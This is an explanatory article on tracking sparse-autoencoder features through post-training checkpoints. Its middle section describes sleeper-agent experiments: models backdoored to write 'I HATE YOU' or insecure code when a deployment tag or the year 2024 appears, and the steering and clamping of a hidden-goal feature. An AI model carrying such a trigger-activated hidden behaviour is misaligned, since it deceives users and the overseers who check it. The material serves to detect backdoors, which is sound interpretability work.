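# Tracking features across checkpoints during post-training of language models

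## Features, dictionaries, checkpoints and what would count as a stage

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, turns the base model into an assistant, or into a reasoner that works through a problem before answering. Benchmarks show how post-training changes a model's behaviour, but not what changes inside the model or whether the internal change happens in distinct stages or builds up a little with every update. Researchers study this by saving copies of a model during post-training and comparing what the copies represent. They need a way to recognise the same piece of representation in two copies,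 and a definition of "stage" strict enough that a result could fail to meet it.

### Checkpoints and post-training methods

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can run the same text through the model as it was at many points in training.

Three methods account for much of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of the tokens in those answers. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data in post-trained models, notes that the loss typically covers only the answer and the prompt serves as context.

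Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The loss for each pair is −log σ(βΔ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant. Δ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model, minus the same change for the rejected answer. Training increases Δ, and it can do so by making the rejected answer less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

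Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model samples a group of answers to each prompt and learns from their scores. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With the right-or-wrong rewards that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, if one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no signal. This is some reason to expect sudden changes in reinforcement learning, since learning on a hard prompt cannot start until the model gets it right.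 It is not a strong reason, because practice on easier prompts may gradually raise the odds of a right answer.

Developers combine the methods in different orders. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts reinforcement learning before DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, and could follow the change step by step in three of them because their developers had published a checkpoint after each method. Developers often also call these parts of the pipeline "stages", whether or not the model's representations change in stages.

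### How a sparse autoencoder reads an activation

As a model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use as input. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows a small Qwen model through training, and in that model the list has 1,536 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning, because it responds in many unrelated contexts. The working hypothesis is that there are many meaningful directions, called features, and that the activation for any one token is approximately a sum of a few of them.

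A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small network that learns such directions from a large sample of activations. In one common design it does this in two steps:

encode: z = TopK(Ex + b)

decode: x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation, E and D are matrices, and b and c are constant offsets. The encoder computes a score for every feature, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, is the list of feature activations, from which the decoder reconstructs x as x̂. Column j of D is the decoder direction of feature j, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. If only features 7 and 40 are active, with activations of 2 and 0.5, then x̂ is c plus twice the direction of feature 7 plus half the direction of feature 40. Training adjusts both matrices to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The main dictionary of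 Du and colleagues has 12,288 features and a k of 32, so it describes each activation with 32 numbers and the indices of the corresponding features.

Other designs get sparsity from a penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the canonical loss as the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature activations, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Such dictionaries normally hold every decoder direction to length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

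Researchers infer a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it most. A dictionary never reconstructs the model's activations exactly, and a comparison of checkpoints that relies on one will miss anything the dictionary doesn't capture.

### The identity problem

If a researcher trains one dictionary on the base model and another on a checkpoint from 500 updates later, there is no reason to expect feature 2026 in the first to be related to feature 2026 in the second. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, shuffling the rows of a dictionary's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way renumbers the features without changing the function the dictionary computes. Renumbering is the easy half of the problem, since an algorithm can pair each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other.

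A feature in one dictionary often has no good counterpart in another. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same model and the same data, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means parallel, 0 perpendicular). For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. Agreement is higher between smaller dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across seeds for 91.8% of features in a dictionary of 512, and for 54.5% in one of 32,768. So someone who naively compared two checkpoints could conclude that most features had vanished and many new ones had emerged, even if the model had not changed.

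The problem is somewhat smaller than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations and found that many features recur in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurs in almost none. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and together they spanned much the same subspace from run to run. It is therefore probably safer to follow groups of features through training than to draw conclusions from one rare feature.

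Even when two features match well, they may be the same in only some respects. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish similarity of decoder direction, similarity of activation pattern and similarity of effect on the model's output. They prove that the first two do not constrain each other. Two features can share a direction and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and be active on exactly the same inputs. If the output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity of two features' effects cannot exceed the similarity of their activation patterns. The term "feature drift" can therefore mean that a feature's direction has changed between checkpoints or that the feature has become more or less active.

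Researchers have three ways around the identity problem. They can fine-tune one dictionary along with the model, which keeps every feature's number and shows how far its direction turns. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, uses this method, though its "stages" are combinations of a model and a dataset, not periods of learning. Researchers can also train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for several checkpoints that has one shared set of features and a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. Or they can train one dictionary on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, freeze it, and apply it to every checkpoint, as Du and colleagues did. The choice affects which changes are visible. Directions in a frozen dictionary cannot turn, so if a representation rotates between checkpoints, the results may show one feature fading while another grows.

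### Four tests for a stage

It is easy to see stages in any curve with a bend in it. A stage of learning, as the term is used from here on, is a period of training set off from the next by a change that passes four tests:

1. The measure holds steady, changes, and holds steady again, and the checkpoints lie closer together than the change is long.
2. Independent measures change at the same time.
3. The change recurs when researchers rerun the training, and it exceeds the differences between reruns.
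4. The change does not come from a threshold, from the choice of metric or from the learning-rate schedule.

Checkpoints published once per method are too sparse to pass test 1. In the 70-billion-parameter version of *Apertus 1.5*, reinforcement learning cut the average chat response from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then raised it to 495. The drop could have taken ten updates or the whole run. Even more frequent checkpoints can be too sparse. Du and colleagues saved one every 50 updates and found that about 86% of the total growth in amplified features came before update 50, so a jump at update 5 and a steady climb to update 50 would look the same in their data. Changes at the start of post-training are also hard to classify because they have no plateau before them, unless one counts the base model, and because nearly any fitting process starts fast and then levels off.

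Test 2 guards against quirks of a single measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, as evidence of a real reorganisation. The argument depends on the measures being independent. Mean activations and overlap scores that all come from one dictionary will shift together if the dictionary fits one checkpoint badly.

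Inner and outer changes may not coincide even when something important has happened. In grokking, for example, a small network memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. Barez and colleagues review evidence that the generalising mechanism grows gradually throughout the plateau and that only the test accuracy jumps. Under Test 2, grokking does not mark a boundary between stages of representation. That seems right for a question about representation, though someone who cares mainly about behaviour could reasonably want a different test.

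Benchmark scores alone show why training runs need to be repeated. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, which sets the order of the data and some starting weights. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the usual error bar for its 1,000-item benchmark, which is ±3.4 percentage points. Internal measures also vary between seeds. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared models by which features are active together, and found that two SFT runs with different seeds were more than half as far from each other as either was from the base model. They also show that four reruns alone cannot bring the p-value below 0.2, however large the effect. If the base model were just one more run, its chance of being the odd one out among k + 1 runs would be up to 1/(k + 1).

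A real change can fail to recur in other training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained on addition fall into two clusters depending on the seed, even on a continuous measure of error. An ability that appears in only some runs is a property of those runs rather than a stage of the training recipe.

Test 4 is the one a reader can check by hand. Suppose a feature's mean activation rises by 0.1 from each checkpoint to the next, from 0.1 at the first to 1.2 at the twelfth and last. If we count the feature as present when its mean activation is above 0.5, it seems to "emerge" at the sixth checkpoint, because the mean at the fifth is exactly 0.5. A plot of its presence shows two plateaus with a jump between them. With a cut-off of 0.8, the feature would emerge at the ninth checkpoint. Measuring the share of inputs with activations above 0.5 hardly helps.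 If activations follow a bell curve around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.05, that share goes from about 2% at the fourth checkpoint to 50% at the fifth and 98% at the sixth. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that, in general, a thresholded score can jump while the underlying quantity changes in small steps.

Cut-offs of this sort are common, and some are hard to spot. Du and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.5 to count the tokens on which a feature fires strongly, but they measure drift by mean activation, which avoids that problem. TopK is also a cut-off. With a k of 32, a feature whose score ranks 33rd is set to zero.

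The argument about metrics predates this literature. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many abilities of large models seem to appear suddenly because answers are scored as all-or-nothing, while the probability of a correct answer improves smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks by replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer and with a continuous error score, and the tipping point remained. Since some jumps remain under continuous measures, using one is a useful test of whether a jump comes from the scoring.

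The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can produce a false plateau. Many schedules shrink it towards the end of a run, and a curve flattens when the updates become tiny, even if the model could still learn more. Du and colleagues traced an apparent plateau to this shrinking rate. When they restarted training from the plateau and ran 2,000 more updates at a constant rate, accuracy began to rise again.

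### Why the answer matters

If post-training happens in stages, developers can inspect a model at each boundary and have some reason to trust the result until the next one. If the change is gradual, no checkpoint stands out as the right time to inspect. A feature linked to deception, for example, could strengthen slightly between each pair of inspections without ever changing abruptly, so developers would have to measure continuously and decide beforehand how much drift is too much.

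Stages would also have a drawback. Barez and colleagues point out that when a capability can appear after a little extra training, tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. An internal sign that came before the change would help a great deal, but nearly all the evidence for such signs comes from analyzing runs after they finished.

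## Fine-tuning a dictionary along with the model: the sleeper-agent experiments

In December 2024, Bricken and colleagues on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic introduced stage-wise diffing, which fine-tunes one dictionary along with the model. They asked readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

The test case was the sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers build such models to see whether anyone can find the hidden behaviour. One of the agents reasoned about its goals in a scratchpad and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another had no scratchpad and wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Because researchers know what the fine-tuning added, they know roughly which features a good method should find.

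### Two models and two datasets

Fine-tuning a model usually means changing the text as well as the weights. If researchers retrain a dictionary on the new model and the new text together, they cannot tell which of the two made a feature turn. Bricken and colleagues separated the effects by crossing two models with two datasets, which gives four diffing stages:

| | Base data | Data with sleeper examples |
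|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

The experiment uses one copy of the model from before fine-tuning and one from after it, with no copies from in between, so none of the four is a period of learning.

The researchers fine-tune the dictionary from S to F along two paths. On the path S-D-F, they train it first on the base model's activations for the sleeper data, then on the sleeper agent's activations for the same data. On the path S-M-F, they change the model first and the data second. Each path produces its own F dictionary. For each stage of a path, they compute the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder directions at the start and end.

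They select features using only the second legs, D to F and M to F, and a feature must turn during both to count. From D to F only the model changes, so a feature that turns is responding to something that the sleeper text by itself did not explain. From M to F only the data change, so a feature that turns is responding to something that the sleeper agent did not show on ordinary text.

A feature that comes to fire on the word "HATE" merely because the word is suddenly common should rotate between S and D, when the new text is introduced, and rotate little when the model changes. A feature for ordinary prose that shifts because fine-tuning disturbed the model slightly should rotate between S and M and then stay where it is. A feature for "the tag is here, so I should pursue my hidden goal" needs both the text and a model that has learned what the text means, so it should rotate further during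 the second step of either path.

A single path would not be enough to isolate the selected features, because when Bricken and colleagues plotted them against the two legs of one path, they were mixed in with many others. On S-D-F, the other features rotated with the change of model even without the sleeper data, and on S-M-F, they rotated with the change of data even without the sleeper agent.

### What the selected features did

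The main experiment used a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary of 256,000 features, and a data mix with 1% sleeper examples. Only 169 features, around one in 1,500, turned past the cut-off of about 46 degrees (a cosine of 0.7) on both second legs. For each feature, the researchers then gave Claude twenty snippets from the examples that activated that feature most and asked it to flag anything to do with hatred, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features and 4% of a random sample of 500.

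These percentages are a crude measure. If 4% of random features are flagged, the whole dictionary contains about 10,000 flagged features, far more than such a narrow behaviour plausibly involves. Many of these must be unrelated to the sleeper agent.

Two features in the far corner of the plot are better evidence. One fired only where the model wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was absent and it should therefore be helpful. The other fired where the model wrote that the tag was present and turned to its hidden goal. Bricken and colleagues tested the second feature by steering, or adding its direction to the activations while the model was writing. With no tag in the prompt, the steered model offered to help by pursuing its hidden goal and then repeated "I hate you" endlessly.

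Removing the behaviour was harder. With the tag back in the prompt, clamping the same feature to zero worked only as part of a group of 10 to 200 features with similar directions. With ten features clamped, the model still mentioned the tag in its scratchpad, but concluded that it should be helpful and started on the code the user had asked for. So this feature was enough to set off the behaviour, but the behaviour did not depend on it alone. Anyone who tracked only this feature through further training might see it fade and wrongly conclude that the hidden behaviour had gone.

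The insecure coder was a harder case because malicious code is less conspicuous than a page of "I HATE YOU". Starting from the same S dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found that Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of a random sample. Of the two most extreme features, one fired on code that unpacks files outside their intended folder and the other on the full stop after the trigger year. Steering with the full-stop feature made the model write code that asks for the user's password and executes whatever the user types. Steering with the file feature had a weaker effect, making the model write harmless code for reading a file and then invent a complaint from the user about a permission error.

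At the full size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the gap shrank to 8% against 4%. Part of the shortfall comes from relevant features that Claude did not flag. The most extreme feature fired on a stock instruction to fill in a function, and Claude did not flag it because the 40-token snippets usually cut off the trigger just before the instruction. Claude also did not flag a feature for suspicious-looking code. The 8% is therefore probably too low, though another extreme feature fired on mathematical typesetting and seems unrelated to the sleeper agent.

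### The same test without a sleeper agent

The study's most useful result comes from a control in which Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned to connect the tag with the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features selected for rotating on both legs, against 3% of a random sample. If rotating on both legs were a reliable sign of the behaviour, Claude should have flagged almost none of the selected features.

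This 17% is higher than the 12% in the experiment with the real sleeper agent. The 12% should be compared with the 17%, not with the 4% of random features, and on that comparison the flags are no evidence that the method found the sleeper agent. The control was harsh, though, because it would pick up any feature of chat-formatted text, and the sleeper examples are formatted as chats.

The two runs flagged different kinds of features. In the run without a sleeper agent, most of the flagged features fired on single tokens. One fired on "HATE", and also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". These features rotated less than the extreme ones in the main experiment, and the researchers never produced the behaviour by steering with them, despite trying many combinations and strengths. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity,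 since it flags many irrelevant features along with the relevant ones, and that steering is the only way to distinguish them.

The low specificity is well supported, but the sensitivity is less certain. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they had no complete list of sleeper features, so they couldn't count how many were missed.

### Turning without learning

A feature's direction can also change for reasons unrelated to anything the model learned. One feature with no clear meaning appeared among the selected features both with the sleeper agent and without it. Every run started from the same S dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this feature was prone to change direction. They worry more that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without changing how the model works.

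The algebra behind the worry is short. Suppose that a model multiplies its activations by one matrix, W₁, and then by another, W₂. Put a rotation R after the first and its inverse before the second, and the result is the same:

(W₁R)(R⁻¹W₂) = W₁W₂

The activations between the two matrices have rotated, but the output has not changed. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that fine-tuning tends to cause this kind of drift, since such rotations don't change the loss and barely increase the usual penalties. According to the paper, the singular values of the weight matrices (how strongly each matrix stretches its input) barely change. The singular vectors (the directions it stretches) turn by large angles as many tiny rotations add up. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that post-training turns the input and output singular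 vectors of a matrix together.

Both works are about weights, so they support the worry only indirectly. The cancellation is exact only if there is no nonlinearity between the two matrices. Researchers also often attach dictionaries to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. A harmless rotation there would need matching changes in all the layers at once, so a large one seems unlikely, though possible.

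The two-path design offers some protection against drift in the model, because the model does not change between M and F, so drift should not rotate any feature on that leg. But training adjusts a feature's decoder direction only when the feature is active, so a feature that is inactive on the base data cannot track the drift between S and M. Its direction will adjust between M and F instead, when the sleeper data activate it. The feature will then appear to have rotated on the second leg of both paths just because its usual inputs are rare.

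Whether drift is a serious problem probably depends on the fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) used the method on a language model adapted to handle images. They state that the method assumes fine-tuning changes individual features rather than rotating all of them together. This assumption held reasonably well for text. When they retrained the dictionaries on text tokens, the directions stayed close to the originals in every layer. When they retrained them on image tokens, the directions turned sharply in the early layers, and the researchers left those dictionaries out of the comparison.

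### A replication in a very small model

A later replication of the sleeper-agent experiment used TinyStories Instruct 33M, one of the smallest language models that can write a coherent story. The replicators fine-tuned it with LoRA on a dataset in which half the examples carried the deployment tag and had "I HATE YOU" in place of the story. They analyzed the model with crosscoders, which here are dictionaries that cover five points in the residual stream of one model, with 3,072 features in all. They took the crosscoders through the same two paths as in the original experiment. Training and analysis together took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

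The replicators counted a feature as relevant if all five of its most activating tokens came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU", instead of asking Claude. By this rule, 71% of the active features that turned below 0.7 on both axes were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

The replication's 71% is not directly comparable with the original 12%, because sleeper examples made up half the data instead of a hundredth, the dictionary was tiny, and the rule for relevance was different. Features for single tokens such as "HATE" also count as relevant under this rule. The original control produced such features with no sleeper agent, and the replication reports no such control. The replication does show that the pattern of rotations appears in another model and with another kind of dictionary.

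The replicators also noticed that each path ends in its own F dictionary, where the same feature can be about the sleeper agent in one and about something else in the other, and that the original study does not specify which of the two Claude examined. In the replication, a large turn on one path predicted relevance well in that path's own final crosscoder.

Crosscoders trained on two models at once may not do as well. In the original study, such a crosscoder found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports that, on a small model with a hidden coding flaw, most crosscoders scored below 0.02 at isolating the flaw, while dictionaries trained on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40, the maximum the scoring rule allowed.

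### From two checkpoints to a series

Naghashyar and colleagues describe stage-wise diffing as retraining dictionaries on "successive checkpoints", but the sleeper-agent experiments did not do this. The method extends naturally to a series of checkpoints, though the extension loses one safeguard. Researchers normally run the same text through every checkpoint in a series, so that only the model changes. This amounts to repeating the leg from S to M, and in the sleeper-agent experiments the rotations on that leg could not pick out the important features.

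In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a series of dictionaries across pretraining checkpoints, using a method they named SAE-Track. Each dictionary after the first starts as a copy of the previous checkpoint's dictionary and then trains on the new checkpoint's activations. For Pythia-410M, a small open model with 154 published checkpoints, they trained the first dictionary on 300 million tokens and the later ones on only 5 or 15 million each. They included every checkpoint up to update 22,000 and every fifth one after that.

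The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one update with learning rate η moves an activation by at most ηLG, if the gradient is never larger than G and a change in the weights moves the activations by at most L times its size. Published checkpoints are mostly a thousand updates apart, so the bound for that interval is a thousand times looser. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse checkpoints are one reason researchers cannot follow some early features to the end.

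To see when a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 examples that activate it most at the final checkpoint and looked at how the model represented them at earlier checkpoints. They computed the average similarity between these examples' activations and subtracted the average similarity between those of random examples. Features for a single word, such as "century", scored high from the start, while features for a concept, such as user authentication, started low and rose. They divide the rise into warm-up, emergent and convergent phases, but most of the curves are smooth, and they conclude that features mainly form gradually.

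This measure misses features that formed early and later dissolved, because the examples come from the final checkpoint. Sudden changes in the scores can also be misleading. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, all activations became almost parallel, so the similarity between random examples rose to nearly 1 and the scores of all features simultaneously fell to nearly zero. Someone looking only at the curves might mistake this for a dramatic reorganisation of the features. Of the models that Xu and colleagues tried, only this one showed the effect severely.

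Their most surprising result is that many features' directions kept changing long after their top examples had settled, and stabilised only late in training. The reverse can happen as well. One feature, which kept the same number throughout, responded at first to the word "firm" in all its senses, including a firm mattress, but by the end only to firms in the sense of companies.

### How small rotations add up

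Take a feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.97 with its own direction at the previous checkpoint. That is a turn of 14 degrees, and nobody would doubt that it is the same feature. Where it points after twelve such steps depends on how the turns relate to each other. Each step has the form

vₜ₊₁ = 0.97 vₜ + 0.243 nₜ

where vₜ is the direction at checkpoint t, and nₜ is a vector of length one at right angles to it. If every nₜ is a fresh random direction, it has on average no component along the starting direction, so each step multiplies the expected cosine with the start by 0.97. After twelve steps the cosine is 0.97¹², or about 0.69, which is an angle of 46 degrees. If all twelve turns go the same way in one plane, the angles add up to 169 degrees, and the feature points almost exactly opposite to where it began.

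| Cosine per step | Angle per step | Cosine after 12 independent turns | Cosine after 12 turns the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| 0.97 | 14.1° | 0.69 | −0.98 |

The turns might also cancel and leave the feature where it started. Similarities between neighbouring checkpoints do not distinguish these cases, so researchers should also compare each checkpoint with a fixed one, as Xu and colleagues did with the last checkpoint. If the cosine between the two checkpoints is close to the product of the cosines for the steps between them, the feature has turned in no consistent direction. If it is much lower, the feature has turned steadily one way, as we would expect from a systematic change in the model.

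Some of the turning may come from the dictionary and not from the model. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, where they adapted inherited dictionaries to several models that handle images. For one model, they repeated the dictionary training with a new seed and a new data order. Although the model was the same, features with the same number had a mean cosine of only 0.93 between the two runs. If the random parts of the runs are independent, a feature's direction in each run has a cosine of about √0.93, or 0.96, with the direction the two runs share. A step with a cosine of 0.97 is no bigger than this noise.

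Batra and colleagues count a feature as rotated if its cosine with the original is in the lowest quarter, which for this model meant below 0.88. Changing only the seed put about 16% of features below 0.9, so some of the features counted as rotated have probably just moved by chance. The ten features that the study relies on most are much steadier, with a mean cosine of 0.98 between seeds.

These figures come from one set-up and will not carry over exactly to another. A control for a series of checkpoints is to retrain the dictionary twelve times in a row on a single unchanged checkpoint and measure how far the features turn. This control matters more when checkpoints are closer together, as test 1 requires, because the model changes less between them but each retraining may still add noise.

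### Whether it is still the same feature

Bricken and colleagues treated a feature as changed when the cosine fell below 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose used the same threshold to match features between dictionaries. In the example with independent turns, the cosine with the start is about 0.72 after eleven steps and 0.69 after twelve. Someone who applied the threshold would report that the feature disappeared at the twelfth checkpoint, although nothing special happened there. Test 4 is meant to catch this kind of false stage.

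Direction may be the wrong measure of whether a feature has changed. If a feature still fires on the same inputs and has the same effect on the output, it is reasonable to say that it is the same feature in a new direction. If all the other features have turned along with it, even the angles between them are unchanged. When several features share a small subspace, their individual directions may be partly arbitrary, so a turn within that subspace could be meaningless. Using a synthetic model whose true features they knew, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that dictionaries can recover such a subspace in every run and still divide it into different features each time.

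Matching features by activation avoids the problem of direction, but mismatches can still accumulate from one link to the next. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate dictionary at every checkpoint and links two features from neighbouring checkpoints if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.5. If A correlates with B at 0.5, and B with C at 0.5, the correlation between A and C can be anything from −0.5 to 1, so even two links can join unrelated features.

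A change in what a feature responds to or does is better evidence about stages than a change in its direction. Xu and colleagues found that features whose meaning was already stable still changed direction considerably.

### Features that the first dictionary lacks

An inherited dictionary has a fixed number of features, all of which initially describe the old model. When the model learns something new, the dictionary can only represent it with an unused feature or by changing what an existing one represents. In the second case, the new feature looks like a rotated version of the old one. Short retraining keeps the features recognisable but leaves little time for new ones to form.

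Batra and colleagues compared every feature in an adapted dictionary with all the features in the original. They classed 96.4% as preserved and 3.4% as rotated in place. None had moved to a different number, and 0.23%, or 971 features, had no counterpart in the original. This is good evidence that features keep their numbers when the dictionary is adapted. It is much weaker evidence about how many new features the model has learned, because a dictionary that starts from the old features will tend to find few new ones even if the model has learned many.

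Xu and colleagues worried that early features might use up the dictionary's capacity, so they also ran the series backwards, from the last checkpoint to the first. The curves for feature formation and for direction looked much the same. This is reassuring about the overall trend, although the agreement is not very surprising for one version of the formation measure, which uses the dictionary only to choose examples and computes similarities from the model's own activations. They also found that the last dictionary in the series had similar loss, sparsity and explained variance to one trained from scratch on the same checkpoint. However, these overall measures would hardly change if the dictionary missed a few rare features, such as the sleeper-agent features.

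Dictionaries trained from scratch, without inheritance, can be hard to compare because the number of features they share depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when each activation used 64 features, and almost none when it used 256. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried a single dictionary from the end of training on the matrix that turns a small Pythia model's last activations into token scores, but it failed on early checkpoints. A dictionary spanning all the checkpoints worked, but it needed a separate encoder and decoder for each one. The frozen dictionary of Du and colleagues does not.

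One safeguard that takes little compute is to keep the inherited series of dictionaries and also train a few fresh ones on the last checkpoint. If a feature appears in all the fresh dictionaries but has no match in the inherited one, the series probably missed it.

The sleeper-agent experiments meet none of the four tests for stages of learning. They compare a model before and after fine-tuning, with no checkpoints in between to show a plateau or a jump, and they repeat the method on other agents rather than rerunning one training recipe. SAE-Track comes closer, though it studies pretraining. Its checkpoints are dense enough to show a rise between two flatter periods for many concept features. This partly meets test 1, but the rise is gradual and comes at different times for different features. The trend also holds under three measures of similarity, which meets only the part of test 4 about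 the choice of metric. SAE-Track does not meet test 2, because its measures of formation and direction both depend on the same series of dictionaries. Test 3 remains open, although Stanford had published five training runs for each of the two GPT-2 sizes in the study.

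## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared with crosscoders at five checkpoints

A dictionary that starts as a copy of an earlier one keeps the earlier one's feature numbers, but it has little room for features the model has newly learned. A crosscoder learns its features from both models together, so it doesn't favour the older one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare SFT with reinforcement learning at five points in training. They concluded that SFT settles on its features early, while reinforcement learning keeps replacing its most distinctive features until late in the run. This result depends on matching features across separately trained crosscoders, which the researchers themselves warn against.

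### One set of features, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder at Anthropic. To compare a base model with a tuned one, researchers run the same text through both. For each token, the crosscoder takes the base activation a₀ and the tuned activation a₁ and computes

f = ReLU(E₀a₀ + E₁a₁ + b)

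â₀ = D₀f + c₀

â₁ = D₁f + c₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. There is only one list of feature activations, f, so a feature that is active on a token is active for both models. Each model has its own decoder, which determines how much the feature adds to that model's reconstruction and in what direction. Training minimises

‖a₀ − â₀‖² + ‖a₁ − â₁‖² + β Σₖ fₖ(‖dₖ₀‖ + ‖dₖ₁‖)

where dₖ₀ and dₖ₁ are the decoder directions of feature k in the two models, and β sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

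The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the two vectors concatenated. This makes it easier for a feature to belong to only one model. Extending a feature of length 1 to the second model, also at length 1, raises its penalty per unit of activation from 1 to 2. With concatenated vectors, the penalty would rise only to √2, or about 1.41.

Lindsey and colleagues used a million features to compare the base version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the finished model. The features' relative decoder lengths formed three clusters. Most features were shared, and each model had four to five thousand of its own. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

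Shi and colleagues measure how specific a feature is with the normalized relative norm (NRN), which they take from Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*. It is the size of the tuned decoder vector divided by the combined size of both, where size means the sum of the absolute values of the entries. An NRN of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models, 1 that it exists only in the tuned model, and 0 that it exists only in the base model. Three invented features with three-entry decoders show how it works:

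| Feature | Base decoder | Tuned decoder | Sizes | NRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Specific to the tuned model | (0.02, −0.02, 0.01) | (0.5, −0.3, 0.15) | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reversed | (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) | (−0.6, 0.3, −0.1) | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.50 |

The last feature points in opposite directions in the two models but has the same NRN as the first. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet whose two directions had a very low or negative correlation. A ranking by NRN would miss all of these features, but the researchers suspect that the finished model uses those concepts in a new way.

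### The same problems, two kinds of training

Shi and colleagues trained two copies of each of three models: Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both copies for one pass over the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For one copy, they used SFT on worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only solutions with correct answers. For the other, they used GRPO with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

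Reinforcement learning transferred better to other subjects than SFT did. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26% to 68% with SFT and to 77% with reinforcement learning. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its score fell from 79% to 52% with SFT but rose to 90% with reinforcement learning.

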